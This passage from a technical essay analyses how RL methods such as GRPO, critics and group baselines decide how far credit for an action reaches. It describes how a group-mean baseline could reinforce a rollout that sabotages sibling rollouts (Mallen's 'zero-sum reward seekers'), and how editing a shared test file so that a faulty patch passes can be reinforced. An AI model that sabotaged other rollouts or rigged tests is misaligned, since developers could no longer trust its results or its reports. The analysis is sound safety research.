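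The result does not depend on even odds. Once the policy is fixed, yesterday's gift doesn't change the probabilities of today's choice, so the gift multiplies a gradient that averages to zero. If the agent can see the gift and responds to it, the average is still zero for lucky and unlucky days separately. Cooperating today therefore gets no credit for tending to follow a good start. Carlsmith compares these algorithms to causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it causes.

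Individual updates are still noisy, even though the cancellation holds on average. In the table, a typical update is about 10 units away from the average of −1. After 100 independent days, the average update would still have a typical error of about 1, as large as the effect itself. Noise could therefore make the agent more cooperative in a short training run, but it could also make the agent defect sooner, so it is not an incentive to cooperate.

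Group sampling can cancel inherited gifts in every update, which removes all the noise they add. Suppose eight siblings start from the same state, and three cooperate while five defect. If they all inherited a gift, each cooperator gets a reward of 10 and each defector gets 11, with a mean of 10.625. If none did, the rewards are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.625. In both cases, subtracting the group mean gives each cooperator an advantage of −0.625 and each defector +0.375.

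This works only if the siblings share the whole starting state, which may include more than the prompt. For example, two coding agents can receive the same prompt while one starts in a folder containing an earlier agent's notes and the other starts in an empty folder. The notes raise one sibling's reward relative to the other's. If the software assigns the folders independently of what the agents do next, the effect still averages out for a simple baseline, but individual updates become noisier.

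### One final reward for every token

Applying one final reward to every token in a rollout spreads credit only within that rollout.

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, compares two ways of treating a model's answer. One treats the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action with reward R(y). The other treats each token as an action and gives it the rewards that come afterwards. With a single final reward, the two calculations are identical:

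$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The policy gradient sums over the tokens of one answer, so it excludes the next rollout's reward whether the software copies R(y) to 10 tokens or 10,000. This is still true if rewards arrive during the answer and every token gets their total. Tokens then also get credit for rewards that came before them, which adds noise to the gradient estimate but contributes zero on average.

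The useful tokens are harder to find in a longer episode. Jang points out that the variance of the gradient can grow with the square of the number of tokens in the worst case. An early decision in a long run can receive credit for a much later result, but the same reward also multiplies the gradients of thousands of irrelevant tokens. A long incentivized episode therefore lets training favor patient behavior but doesn't ensure that it will do so quickly.

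The same kind of action can also have different spans at different stages of training. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Minecraft. In one stage, they gave each action a reward of 1 if it matched the correct one in their data. In a later stage, the agent played through a whole task, and they rewarded it for success, with a penalty for using more tokens. Both stages used GRPO. If the task is to cut down a tree, turning towards it gets credit in the earlier stage for matching the data, and in the later stage when the tree comes down many steps afterwards.

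### How a critic can carry credit further

A critic can move the boundary, depending on how the software uses it. In Lambert's sample code, the critic serves only as a baseline. The advantage is the return the rollout earned minus the critic's earlier prediction, G_t − V(s_t). Because the critic makes that prediction from the situation before the action, its effect on the policy gradient averages to zero. The code also resets the running total of returns at the final token, so nothing that happens later contributes to the returns of the tokens before it.

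Many methods also use the critic's predictions in place of future rewards, which is called *bootstrapping*. The simplest version gives an action the advantage

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value V(s_{t+1}) depends on where the action led, so it does not cancel. When a rollout stops at a time limit, the software either treats the limit as a real ending and sets the value of later rewards to zero, or treats it as an interruption and adds the critic's estimate of the rewards the agent would have received by continuing.

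In the daily dilemma, this choice can reverse what training teaches. Suppose the critic can see at midnight whether a gift is waiting. From earlier days, it has learned that a morning with a gift is worth 10 more than a morning without one. An agent that cooperates gets no reward today but ends in a state whose value is 10 units higher. The expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = (10\gamma - 1)\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

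With a discount of 0.99, the gradient is +8.9 times dp/dθ, even though every rollout still lasts one day. Training favors cooperation whenever γ is above 0.1. The gradient goes back to −1 times dp/dθ if the software marks midnight as a real ending, or if the critic's input does not show whether the gift was made, because the critic then gives both midnights the same value.

Pardo and colleagues tested this difference on the hopping robot. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The critic had learned the value of different positions from many short runs, and at each cut-off it estimated the value of the hopping that would have followed. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same technique on other simulated walkers, and warns that researchers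 often overlook this setting or leave it out of their descriptions. Finding the length of an incentivized episode may therefore require reading the training code.

In the robot experiments, Pardo and colleagues' method gave credit for how the same run might have continued past the time limit. The environment reset at the limit, and the method did not connect the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. If a coding agent runs out of time on a ticket, bootstrapping in this way would credit it for leaving the ticket in a promising condition, but not for writing notes that help with an unrelated ticket tomorrow. To credit the notes, the software would have to treat tomorrow's ticket as the state that follows today's, as the daily dilemma does.

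Bootstrapping also complicates Carlsmith's definition. The critic's estimate at midnight is a forecast that enters today's gradient before tomorrow happens. On a strict reading, the incentivized episode therefore still ends at midnight, even though training rewards the agent for giving up reward today to get more tomorrow. But the critic keeps learning from results. If the gifts stopped arriving, its estimate of their value would fall, and training would gradually stop encouraging cooperation. Outcomes on later days thus correct the training signal, though through updates to later actions. For someone worried about what training encourages, it is safer to count such a critic as carrying credit across the boundary.

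Critic-free methods have no value estimate to add when a rollout stops. GRPO credits an action only with reward that the software assigned, so an agent trained on one-day rollouts gets no credit for tomorrow's gift. A grader can still score today's work by its likely benefits tomorrow, as MONA's overseer does, but that forecast is part of today's reward.

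## What group baselines and reward normalization change

GRPO has no critic, but its baseline does bring in rewards from outside the rollout that it is scoring. In a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, every token in rollout i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the other rollouts for the same prompt.

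In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts passed their tests, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.433. Dividing the advantages by it changes each passing rollout's from 0.75 to 1.73 and each failing rollout's from −0.25 to −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

By Carlsmith's definition, using the siblings' rewards extends an action's incentivized episode only if the action can change those rewards.

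### When siblings cannot affect one another

A rollout's own reward is part of the group mean, so subtracting the mean also removes a share of that reward:

$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If every rollout runs in its own copy of the environment, nothing in rollout i can change a sibling's reward. The last term then contributes nothing on average, like any baseline that does not depend on the action. The expected gradient is (G − 1)/G times what it would be without a baseline, a factor that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives for pass/fail rewards. With eight rollouts, the weights move seven eighths as far in the same direction, and raising the learning rate by a seventh can make up the difference.

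In the daily dilemma, eight siblings that start on the same morning and run for one day give an expected gradient of −7/8 times dp/dθ, instead of −1 times dp/dθ. A larger group moves the coefficient closer to −1 but never makes it positive. Grouping does not lengthen the episode, because the siblings are eight versions of the same day and none of them includes the next day.

A group baseline does reduce noise, which can matter a great deal in practice. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics with groups of eight, using the same simple policy-gradient method with either GRPO's advantages or the raw rewards. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% on five English mathematics benchmarks before this training, 38.3% after training with the group advantages, and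 30.9% after training with the raw rewards. Two methods can thus give very different results even though both credit an action with rewards from the same span of time.

### When siblings share a file system or a grader

This argument assumes that rollouts are independent, which developers have to ensure. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), which trains agents to edit spreadsheets, keeps each rollout's workbook separate. According to the paper, rollouts that share a file path could overwrite one another's edits or corrupt the file that the grader scores. *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts every coding trial in a fresh sandbox and controls network access through a component that the agent cannot modify.

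Such sandboxes can still have gaps. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during training, relies on containers that prevent agents from writing outside them. The paper says its guarantee does not cover set-ups where agents can write to remote services or to storage on the host machine.

Suppose that there is such a gap, and let Δ_j be the amount by which an action in rollout i changes the expected reward of rollout j. Before any division by σ, the action's credit is

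$$\Delta_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\Delta_j$$

With a group-mean baseline, the credit for an action is the rollout's own gain minus the average gain across the group, including itself. If an agent in a group of eight lowers each of its seven siblings' rewards by 1 without changing its own, the group mean falls by 7/8, so the action gets a credit of +7/8.

Suppose the agent lowers its own reward by 1 to raise one sibling's reward by 10. The group mean rises by 9/8, so the agent's credit is −2.125. If it instead raises all eight rewards by 1, including its own, the mean also rises by 1 and its credit is 0.

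The results depend on the baseline. The table compares the group mean, the mean over a batch of 512 rollouts, and a fixed number.

| Action | Change in the group's total reward | Credit with the group mean | Credit with a mean over 512 | Credit with a fixed baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Take 1 from each of seven siblings | −7 | +0.875 | +0.014 | 0 |
| Pay 1 to give one sibling 10 | +9 | −2.125 | −1.018 | −1 |
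| Raise all eight rewards by 1 | +8 | 0 | +0.984 | +1 |

With a fixed baseline, the agent's credit depends only on its own reward, not on its siblings' rewards. Using the group mean instead makes training encourage the only action that lowers the group's total reward, and discourage the gift more than twice as strongly as the agent's own loss would justify.

The mean over 512 rollouts acts almost like a fixed baseline because only eight of the rollouts are affected. This is no longer true if the agent can affect rewards across the whole batch, for instance through a grader that all 512 rollouts share. Lowering the other 511 rewards by 1 each then increases the difference between the agent's own reward and the batch mean by 0.998, while raising all 512 rewards by 1 leaves it unchanged.

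All siblings run the same policy, so training can make every one of them worse off. If each rollout lowers every sibling's reward by 1 with probability p, the expected reward per rollout falls by 7p. The expected gradient is still +7/8 times dp/dθ, so training pushes p towards 1. When p reaches 1, each rollout has lost 7 units of reward and none has an advantage. The gradient here counts a benefit to a sibling as a loss, whereas in the one-day dilemma it only left out the benefit to the next day's agent.

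Under Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode now includes the action's effects on the siblings and lasts until the last sibling it can affect receives a reward. A rollout that finishes in five minutes may have a sibling that runs for two hours. Under Mallen's definition, the episode is still a single rollout, because the siblings don't share a reward. A model that pursues only its own reward would gain nothing by harming the siblings, but training with a group mean favors a model that harms them.

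### Zero-sum reward seekers

In an appendix to the Redwood Research essay, Mallen describes *zero-sum reward seekers*, models that want their reward to be high compared with what other rollouts get on the same or similar inputs. He says that if a GRPO rollout found a way to sabotage the rewards of other rollouts in its group, training would select for that behavior. He thinks such models might be less likely to collude with one another.

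Mallen adds that training with a critic might select for hostility towards rollouts on merely similar inputs. A saboteur would get direct credit this way only if the critic learned from the sabotaged rollouts before scoring the saboteur. If the software fixes the critic's predictions before grading the batch, sabotage within that batch can't change them.

No published experiment appears to have given siblings a way to sabotage one another and checked whether GRPO teaches them to do it. The closest evidence concerns rewards that depend on the whole group by design, such as a bonus for giving a different answer from one's siblings. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved a general result for such rewards. Apart from a constant factor, the expected update for an action is the gradient of

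$$\text{own reward}+\alpha\times\text{siblings' total reward}$$

with each rollout treating its siblings' policy as fixed. For GRPO without the division by σ, α is −1/(G − 1). It is 0 for a fixed baseline, and it would have to be +1 for training to raise the group's total. In a group of eight, α is −1/7, which gives the credits in the table once multiplied by 7/8. Larger groups bring α closer to zero without making it positive.

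Gao and colleagues then tested their predictions on a 9-billion-parameter language model. In one test, the model answered four-option questions with a single letter. The options were worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a rollout earned a bonus if its answer differed from its sibling's. With two rollouts per question, either both get the bonus or neither does, so it cancels when the software subtracts their mean reward. GRPO taught the model to give the best option every time, even when the bonus was five times that option's value. In all 12 runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction, the final answer probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total.

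A more realistic test used survey questions and aimed to make the model's answers vary as people's do. Under GRPO with two rollouts, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and the error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward, and it cut the error to 0.08.

These experiments confirm that a group mean can cancel or reverse credit for effects on siblings when training a real language model. However, the reward formula created those effects, so no agent had to discover a way into a sibling's files. Training can reinforce sabotage only if an agent tries it at least occasionally.

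A rollout might lower its siblings' rewards even if the model has no information that they exist. Suppose that eight rollouts share a search service that slows down under heavy use. A rollout that sends hundreds of unnecessary queries may cause its siblings to run out of time. If the extra queries don't lower its own reward, its advantage rises because the siblings' lower rewards reduce the group mean. Developers might notice, because average reward would fall as the behavior became more common.

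Team-GRPO would be difficult to apply to this case, and isolating the rollouts is simpler. For a diversity bonus, the software can work out what the group would have earned without one of its answers, usually with a little arithmetic. To do the same for the search service, it would have to rerun the other seven rollouts without the eighth.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number. Cesista (2025), in *GRPO's Main Flaw*, gives the example of seven rollouts with rewards of −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the rewards by five leaves the advantages unchanged at about −1.08, 0 and 1.08. Cesista objects that this discards useful information when an agent completes several tasks in one run, since a very high reward then means the agent got many things right.

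Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't credit an action for anything that happens after its rollout. In the one-day dilemma, defecting always adds 1 to the agent's own reward. If the rewards of the other rollouts in the group stay the same, raising a rollout's reward never lowers its scaled advantage, so GRPO still favors defection.

For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update exactly. Let s₊ be the average gradient of log-probability over the passing rollouts and s₋ the average over the failing ones. The update from one group is

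$$\sigma\,(s_+-s_-)$$

Without the division, it would be σ² times the same difference. For the group with two passes, the multiplier is 0.433 with the division and 0.188 without it. When half the rollouts pass, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. The division therefore increases the influence of lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identified the quantity that this procedure maximizes. Let p be the probability that the model passes on a given prompt. In a very large group, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is

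$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

Ordinary policy gradient training raises the average of p over all prompts, whereas GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Both quantities increase with p on any single prompt, but the two methods weigh prompts differently. Under GRPO, a small improvement in p gets a weight of 2 on a prompt that the model passes half the time, and 4.59 on one that it passes 5% or 95% of the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

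The bias can affect which habits training keeps. For example, a habit might raise the pass rate from 5% to 6% on one prompt and lower it from 50% to 48% on another. This makes the model worse on average, but the arcsine objective favors the habit because the 1-point gain has a weight of 4.59 and the 2-point loss has a weight of 2, so the gain counts for 4.59 and the loss for only 4.

The effect is weaker in groups of ordinary size. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups contain no pass and provide no learning signal. For groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's formula gives weights of about 2.47 for the hard prompt and 1.86 for the even one, so training would discourage the habit.

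Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured on an existing model. Without the division, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update. With it, their share would be 24.7% for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

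In the same simulation, the pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so progress on one problem could not affect the others. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so the simulation can't show how much the reweighting would help one.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the arcsine or any other rescaling to plain p. A model flexible enough to pass every prompt would maximize each of these objectives by doing so, but the scale of the updates can affect whether it reaches that maximum. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, constructed a case in which every update points in a good direction but the steps are so large that the pass rate falls to zero.

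A developer might train a model on a mix of short and long tasks, with the model failing most attempts at the long ones. Dividing by σ would then give the long tasks more influence over the shared weights, and perhaps strengthen any patience the model learns from them. An action in a ten-minute task would still get credit only for rewards from those ten minutes.

If rollouts in the same group can interfere with one another, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also strengthen the incentive for sabotage. When four of eight rollouts pass, each passing rollout has a scaled advantage of 1. If one of them makes the other three fail, its advantage rises to 2.65. Without the division, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, a smaller increase in both absolute and relative terms.

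### Leave-one-out and batch-wide baselines

Several methods change the baseline or the division. A *leave-one-out* baseline compares each rollout with the mean of the others, so a rollout's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed, keeps the group mean but drops the division by σ and a separate division by response length. *Batch-wide normalization* uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. The table shows the advantages for the group with two passes, assuming half of all rollouts in the batch pass.

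| Method | Passing rollout | Failing rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Batch-wide | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The leave-one-out advantages are 8/7 times those of Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick prove that, for any group size G, the two differ by the factor G/(G − 1), which a change in the learning rate can offset. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, tells engineers to expect leave-one-out to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

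A leave-one-out baseline, which excludes the rollout's own reward, does not prevent sabotage, because the siblings' rewards are still in the baseline. In a group of eight, lowering each sibling's reward by 1 raises the rollout's advantage by 1, compared with 7/8 when the baseline includes its own reward. Raising all eight rewards equally still leaves its advantage unchanged. The leave-one-out baseline is unbiased only if the rollouts are independent.

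Batch-wide normalization largely avoids the difficulty bias because every prompt in the batch gets the same divisor. Liu and colleagues note that this was the usual way to normalize advantages before GRPO. Its drawback is that it makes updates noisier. In the table, the eight advantages add up to −4 because the prompt is harder than the batch average, so an update from this group alone makes most of the responses the model tried less likely. These effects average out over many samples, but subtracting the group mean removes them immediately.

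### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and σ is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software commonly adds a small number to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

For independent rollouts, the probability of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward is under 1% for a prompt that the model passes half the time and about 66% for one that it passes 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight on the Big-Math problems would have identical rewards. The DAPO method discards these groups and samples more prompts until it has enough groups with mixed rewards. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this took 3.5 times as many samples but raised the hardest problems' pass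 rates fastest.

Cheating that makes every rollout in a group pass also produces zero advantage. Suppose an agent edits a test file so that its own faulty patch passes. If the edit affects only its own sandbox and its siblings fail, training reinforces the edit. If all eight rollouts share the test file and the edit makes them all pass, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce it. With a fixed baseline, training would reinforce the edit in both cases. The group mean doesn't prevent reinforcement if some siblings had already failed before the agent changed the shared file, because the agent's reward is then above the mean.

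### Training on pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. It is useful when someone asks a model for several attempts but needs only one good answer. Developers often use it to evaluate models, and some also use it as a training reward, which makes a single reward depend on several rollouts.

If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is

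$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) explain in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, this weight is 5.59 on a prompt with a pass rate of 5% and 0.06 on one with a pass rate of 50%. For isolated rollouts, pass@k therefore also reweights prompts, but much more steeply than the arcsine does.

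This can still change how a model behaves. Suppose two kinds of bug are equally common and look the same, but each needs a different fix. A model that always tries the same fix solves half of them, and so does one that picks a fix at random. With two attempts per bug, the first model still solves half, while the second solves three quarters. Training on pass@2 therefore favors variety, which earns no extra reward in training on single attempts.

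If all eight rollouts in a group received the group's joint reward, their rewards would be identical, and every advantage would be zero after GRPO subtracted the mean. Thrampoulidis and colleagues instead weight each rollout by an estimate of how likely the others were to fail without it.

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and the target is pass@4. The software weights each passing rollout by the fraction of ways to choose three others from the remaining seven in which all three fail. That is 20 of 35 combinations, so the weight is 0.57. If six rollouts had passed, any three others would include a pass, and the weight would be zero.

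This estimate also assumes that sibling rollouts can't interfere with each other. If one of the two passing rollouts makes the other fail, all 35 combinations consist of failures, and the first rollout's weight rises to 1 even though the group's estimated pass@4 falls from 0.79 to 0.5. A method designed to reward collective success would then give a rollout more credit for reducing that success.

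The software can avoid this by giving each group one reward and comparing it with the rewards of other groups, so that every rollout in a group has the same advantage. If the joint reward is the sum of the eight individual rewards and the baseline comes only from other groups, the three actions in the earlier table receive −7, +9 and +8. With a pass@k reward, a rollout that has already passed gains nothing by sabotaging a sibling, and a stuck rollout can receive credit for leaving useful notes for a sibling that might succeed. The whole group is one episode by Mallen's definition. By Carlsmith's definition, an action's incentivized episode lasts as long as its effects in any of the eight rollouts can still change the joint reward.

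In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents on a shared reward of this kind, although the agents worked together on one task instead of making separate attempts. A chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights and sharing files and a message board. Every token any agent produced got the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution.

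During training, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. A review takes the reviewer's time and improves someone else's output. Scoring each agent against the team's average would have counted that improvement against the reviewer. The shared reward lets training reinforce reviews that help the team, though the experiment does not separate the reward's effect from the effects of the deadlines and other training features.

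## Uneven credit inside a single rollout

Every token in a GRPO rollout has the same advantage, but other factors also multiply a token's gradient. Some depend on the length of the answer, and others on how much the token's probability has already changed. These factors can weaken the incentive for actions whose benefits take longer to appear, but they don't bring in rewards from after the rollout.

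### Short and long answers

The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts. If rollout i has T_i tokens, the update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{G\,T_i}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

A token in a 100-token rollout therefore counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Short correct answers are also reinforced more per token than long correct ones. Training thus nudges a model towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

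*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes this problem in a model that learns to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter rollouts were more likely to have a positive advantage, and each of their tokens also got a larger gradient. According to the paper, these two effects together systematically pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The fix came from Dr. GRPO, which divides the loss by a constant instead of the rollout's length.

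Dividing by length can also make a model slower to learn patient behavior. Suppose a coding agent chooses early on between a quick method and a careful one. The quick method takes 100 tokens and passes 60% of the time, while the careful method takes 1,000 tokens and passes 80% of the time. The agent also tries some worse methods, so its overall pass rate is 40%. Before any division by σ, the average advantage is about 0.2 for the quick method and 0.4 for the careful one. After dividing by length, the average push is 0.002 on a token that begins the quick method and 0.0004 on one that begins the careful method.

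Each attempt at the quick method therefore gets five times the reinforcement at first, although the careful method works more often. As the agent shifts to the quick method, the overall pass rate approaches 60% and the quick method's advantage shrinks towards zero. The careful method still has a positive advantage, so the agent can learn it later if it still tries that method sometimes.

### Rollouts that begin with the same words

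Sibling rollouts often begin with the same tokens, and training adds up their pushes on those tokens. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the total. If a set S of rollouts shares a token and everything before it, the token's gradient is the same in all of them and only the multipliers differ:

$$\Big(\sum_{i\in S} w_i A_i\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

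Here w_i is the weight that the software gives to each token in rollout i.

Suppose two rollouts in a group share the same opening. One passes after 100 tokens and the other fails after 1,000, so their advantages are +1 and −1. With equal weights, their pushes on the opening cancel, which makes sense because it led to one pass and one failure. If each push is divided by its rollout's length, the total is 1/100 − 1/1,000, or +0.009 (before dividing by group size, which affects both rollouts equally). Training then makes the opening more likely because the successful rollout happened to be the short one. If the short rollout had failed and the long one had passed, the total would be −0.009.

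The next table shows a group of four rollouts with two different openings.

| Opening | Length | Result | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | Pass | +1 | +0.010 |
| A | 1,000 | Fail | −1 | −0.001 |
| B | 100 | Fail | −1 | −0.010 |
| B | 1,000 | Pass | +1 | +0.001 |

Both openings lead to a pass half the time. Training still favors A, whose successes are quick and whose failures are slow (+0.009, against −0.009 for the other opening).

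Giving every token in the group the same weight removes this bias, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that passing and failing rollouts then influence the update in proportion to their average lengths. In the group of two, the failing rollout supplies 1,000 of the 1,100 tokens, so it has ten times the total weight of the passing one. Their method averages over the tokens of passing and failing rollouts separately, then weights each average by the number of rollouts in it. With one pass and one failure, this is the same as dividing by length, so the push of +0.009 on the shared opening returns. When the two rollouts differ in length, no scheme that gives every token within a rollout the same weight can both cancel the pushes on the opening and give the rollouts equal influence.

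Huang and colleagues used each rule to train two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on the two sets was 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points higher with division by length than with equal token weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each rule gave higher final accuracy on one set. The balanced method had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings. The differences are modest, but developers may not know which bias they have chosen, because training libraries differ from the original GRPO. For example, verl, which Huang and colleagues used, weights tokens equally by default.

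### Step-by-step credit from final rewards

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer, often using a network trained on costly human step labels. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO already gives an equivalent kind of credit when rollouts begin with the same tokens. They define a step as a stretch of tokens shared by the same set of rollouts, and its score as the average final reward of those rollouts.

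The proof relies on a shared token having the same gradient in every rollout that contains it. If three rollouts share a token, adding up their advantages at that token therefore gives the same update as replacing each advantage with the average of the three. The theorem assumes equal token weights and only one update per batch. Dividing by length turns the plain average into the weighted sum that Fontana and colleagues describe.

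Sullivan and Koller give an example with six rollouts. Three begin with the same three tokens and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening has an average reward of 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes it less likely even though it led to the best answer in the group. Within that answer, training reinforces only the part that no other rollout shares.

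The paper calls this a defect because it makes the model less likely to repeat its best answer. But rollouts with that opening did worse on average than the others, so a method that maximizes average reward should discourage it. The paper's modified method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share that token, which weakens the push without changing its direction. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The gains may come from its other effect, which is to stop common openings from crowding out rarer ones.

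In 99.8% of the groups of six rollouts that Sullivan and Koller examined, some rollouts shared a longer opening than all six did. One extra token is enough to count, but the shared portion also grew during training.

The theorem does not change the length of the incentivized episode. The score for an opening includes the rewards of sibling rollouts because they share that opening, and this does not require one rollout to have affected another. Every score still comes from final rewards, so even the first token gets credit for how the rollout ends.

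### Choices made in the same situation

Two agents rarely produce identical text throughout a long task, but they often return to the same web page or the same room in a simulated house. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used these repeated situations to compare individual actions. Their method, GiGPO, first calculates an advantage for each whole rollout, as GRPO does. It then finds environment states that occur more than once in the group, collects the actions taken from each state, and compares their returns. The final advantage is

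$$A(a_t)=A^{E}+\omega A^{S}(a_t)$$

where A^E comes from the whole rollout, A^S comes from the comparison within one state, and ω, which they set to 1, controls the balance. In the second comparison, a reward k steps later counts for only 0.95^k of its value.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent shopping online clicks the wrong item on a page of search results, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another rollout, the agent clicks from the same results page to the next page and fails. GRPO gives both of the successful agent's clicks the same credit. If the purchase comes one step after the right click and earns a reward of 10, the discounted returns are 9.5 for the right click, 8.6 for the wrong click and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives step advantages of +3.5, +2.5 and −6.0. The wrong click still gets positive credit, but less than the right one.

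The successful agent's two clicks are in the same comparison group, so the wrong click affects one of the returns used to compute its own baseline. This can introduce some bias.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks of up to 50 steps, GiGPO's step comparison discounts a reward that arrives 49 steps after an action to 8% of its value. The advantage for the whole rollout has no discount, so an early action also gets full credit for the final result. The combined incentive therefore covers the entire rollout but favors quick success.

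With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO achieved a higher success rate than GRPO in both ALFWorld (86.7% versus 72.8%) and the online shop (65.0% versus 56.8%). Removing either part of the advantage lowered success. If no state repeats, the step comparison contributes nothing and GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO. *State2State* (2026) includes GiGPO as an alternative to GRPO for tasks where a single final reward may be too coarse.

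Sullivan and Koller question whether GRPO needs extra step-level rewards, since it already has hidden ones. However, these hidden rewards exist only where rollouts begin with the same tokens. GiGPO can also compare agents that reached the same page by different routes, and its gains over GRPO suggest that this helps.

### Clipping and momentum

Training software often makes several updates from the same batch. *Clipping* is meant to keep the policy close to the one that produced the rollouts. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The software then maximizes

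$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often about 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that started at 50% gets no further push above 60%, and one that started at 1% gets none above 1.2%. Two tokens in the same rollout, with the same advantage, can therefore reach their limits at different times. On the first update, ρ is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect in training that uses each batch only once.

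AdamW, the usual optimizer for GRPO, computes each update by dividing a running average of recent gradients, called *momentum*, by the square root of a running average of their squares. Fontana and colleagues show that this division largely removes the effect of reward scale. If developers multiply every reward by 100, the gradients, the momentum and the divisor all become 100 times as large, so the update stays the same.

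AdamW cancels a uniform change in scale only if the training objective has no separate penalty for drifting from a reference model and the small constant AdamW adds to the divisor is negligible. Some reinforcement learning software sets this constant 1,000 times larger than the common default. AdamW doesn't cancel non-uniform changes, so raising the rewards for long tasks alone can still give those tasks more influence. It also doesn't undo the reweighting of prompts caused by dividing by each group's standard deviation.

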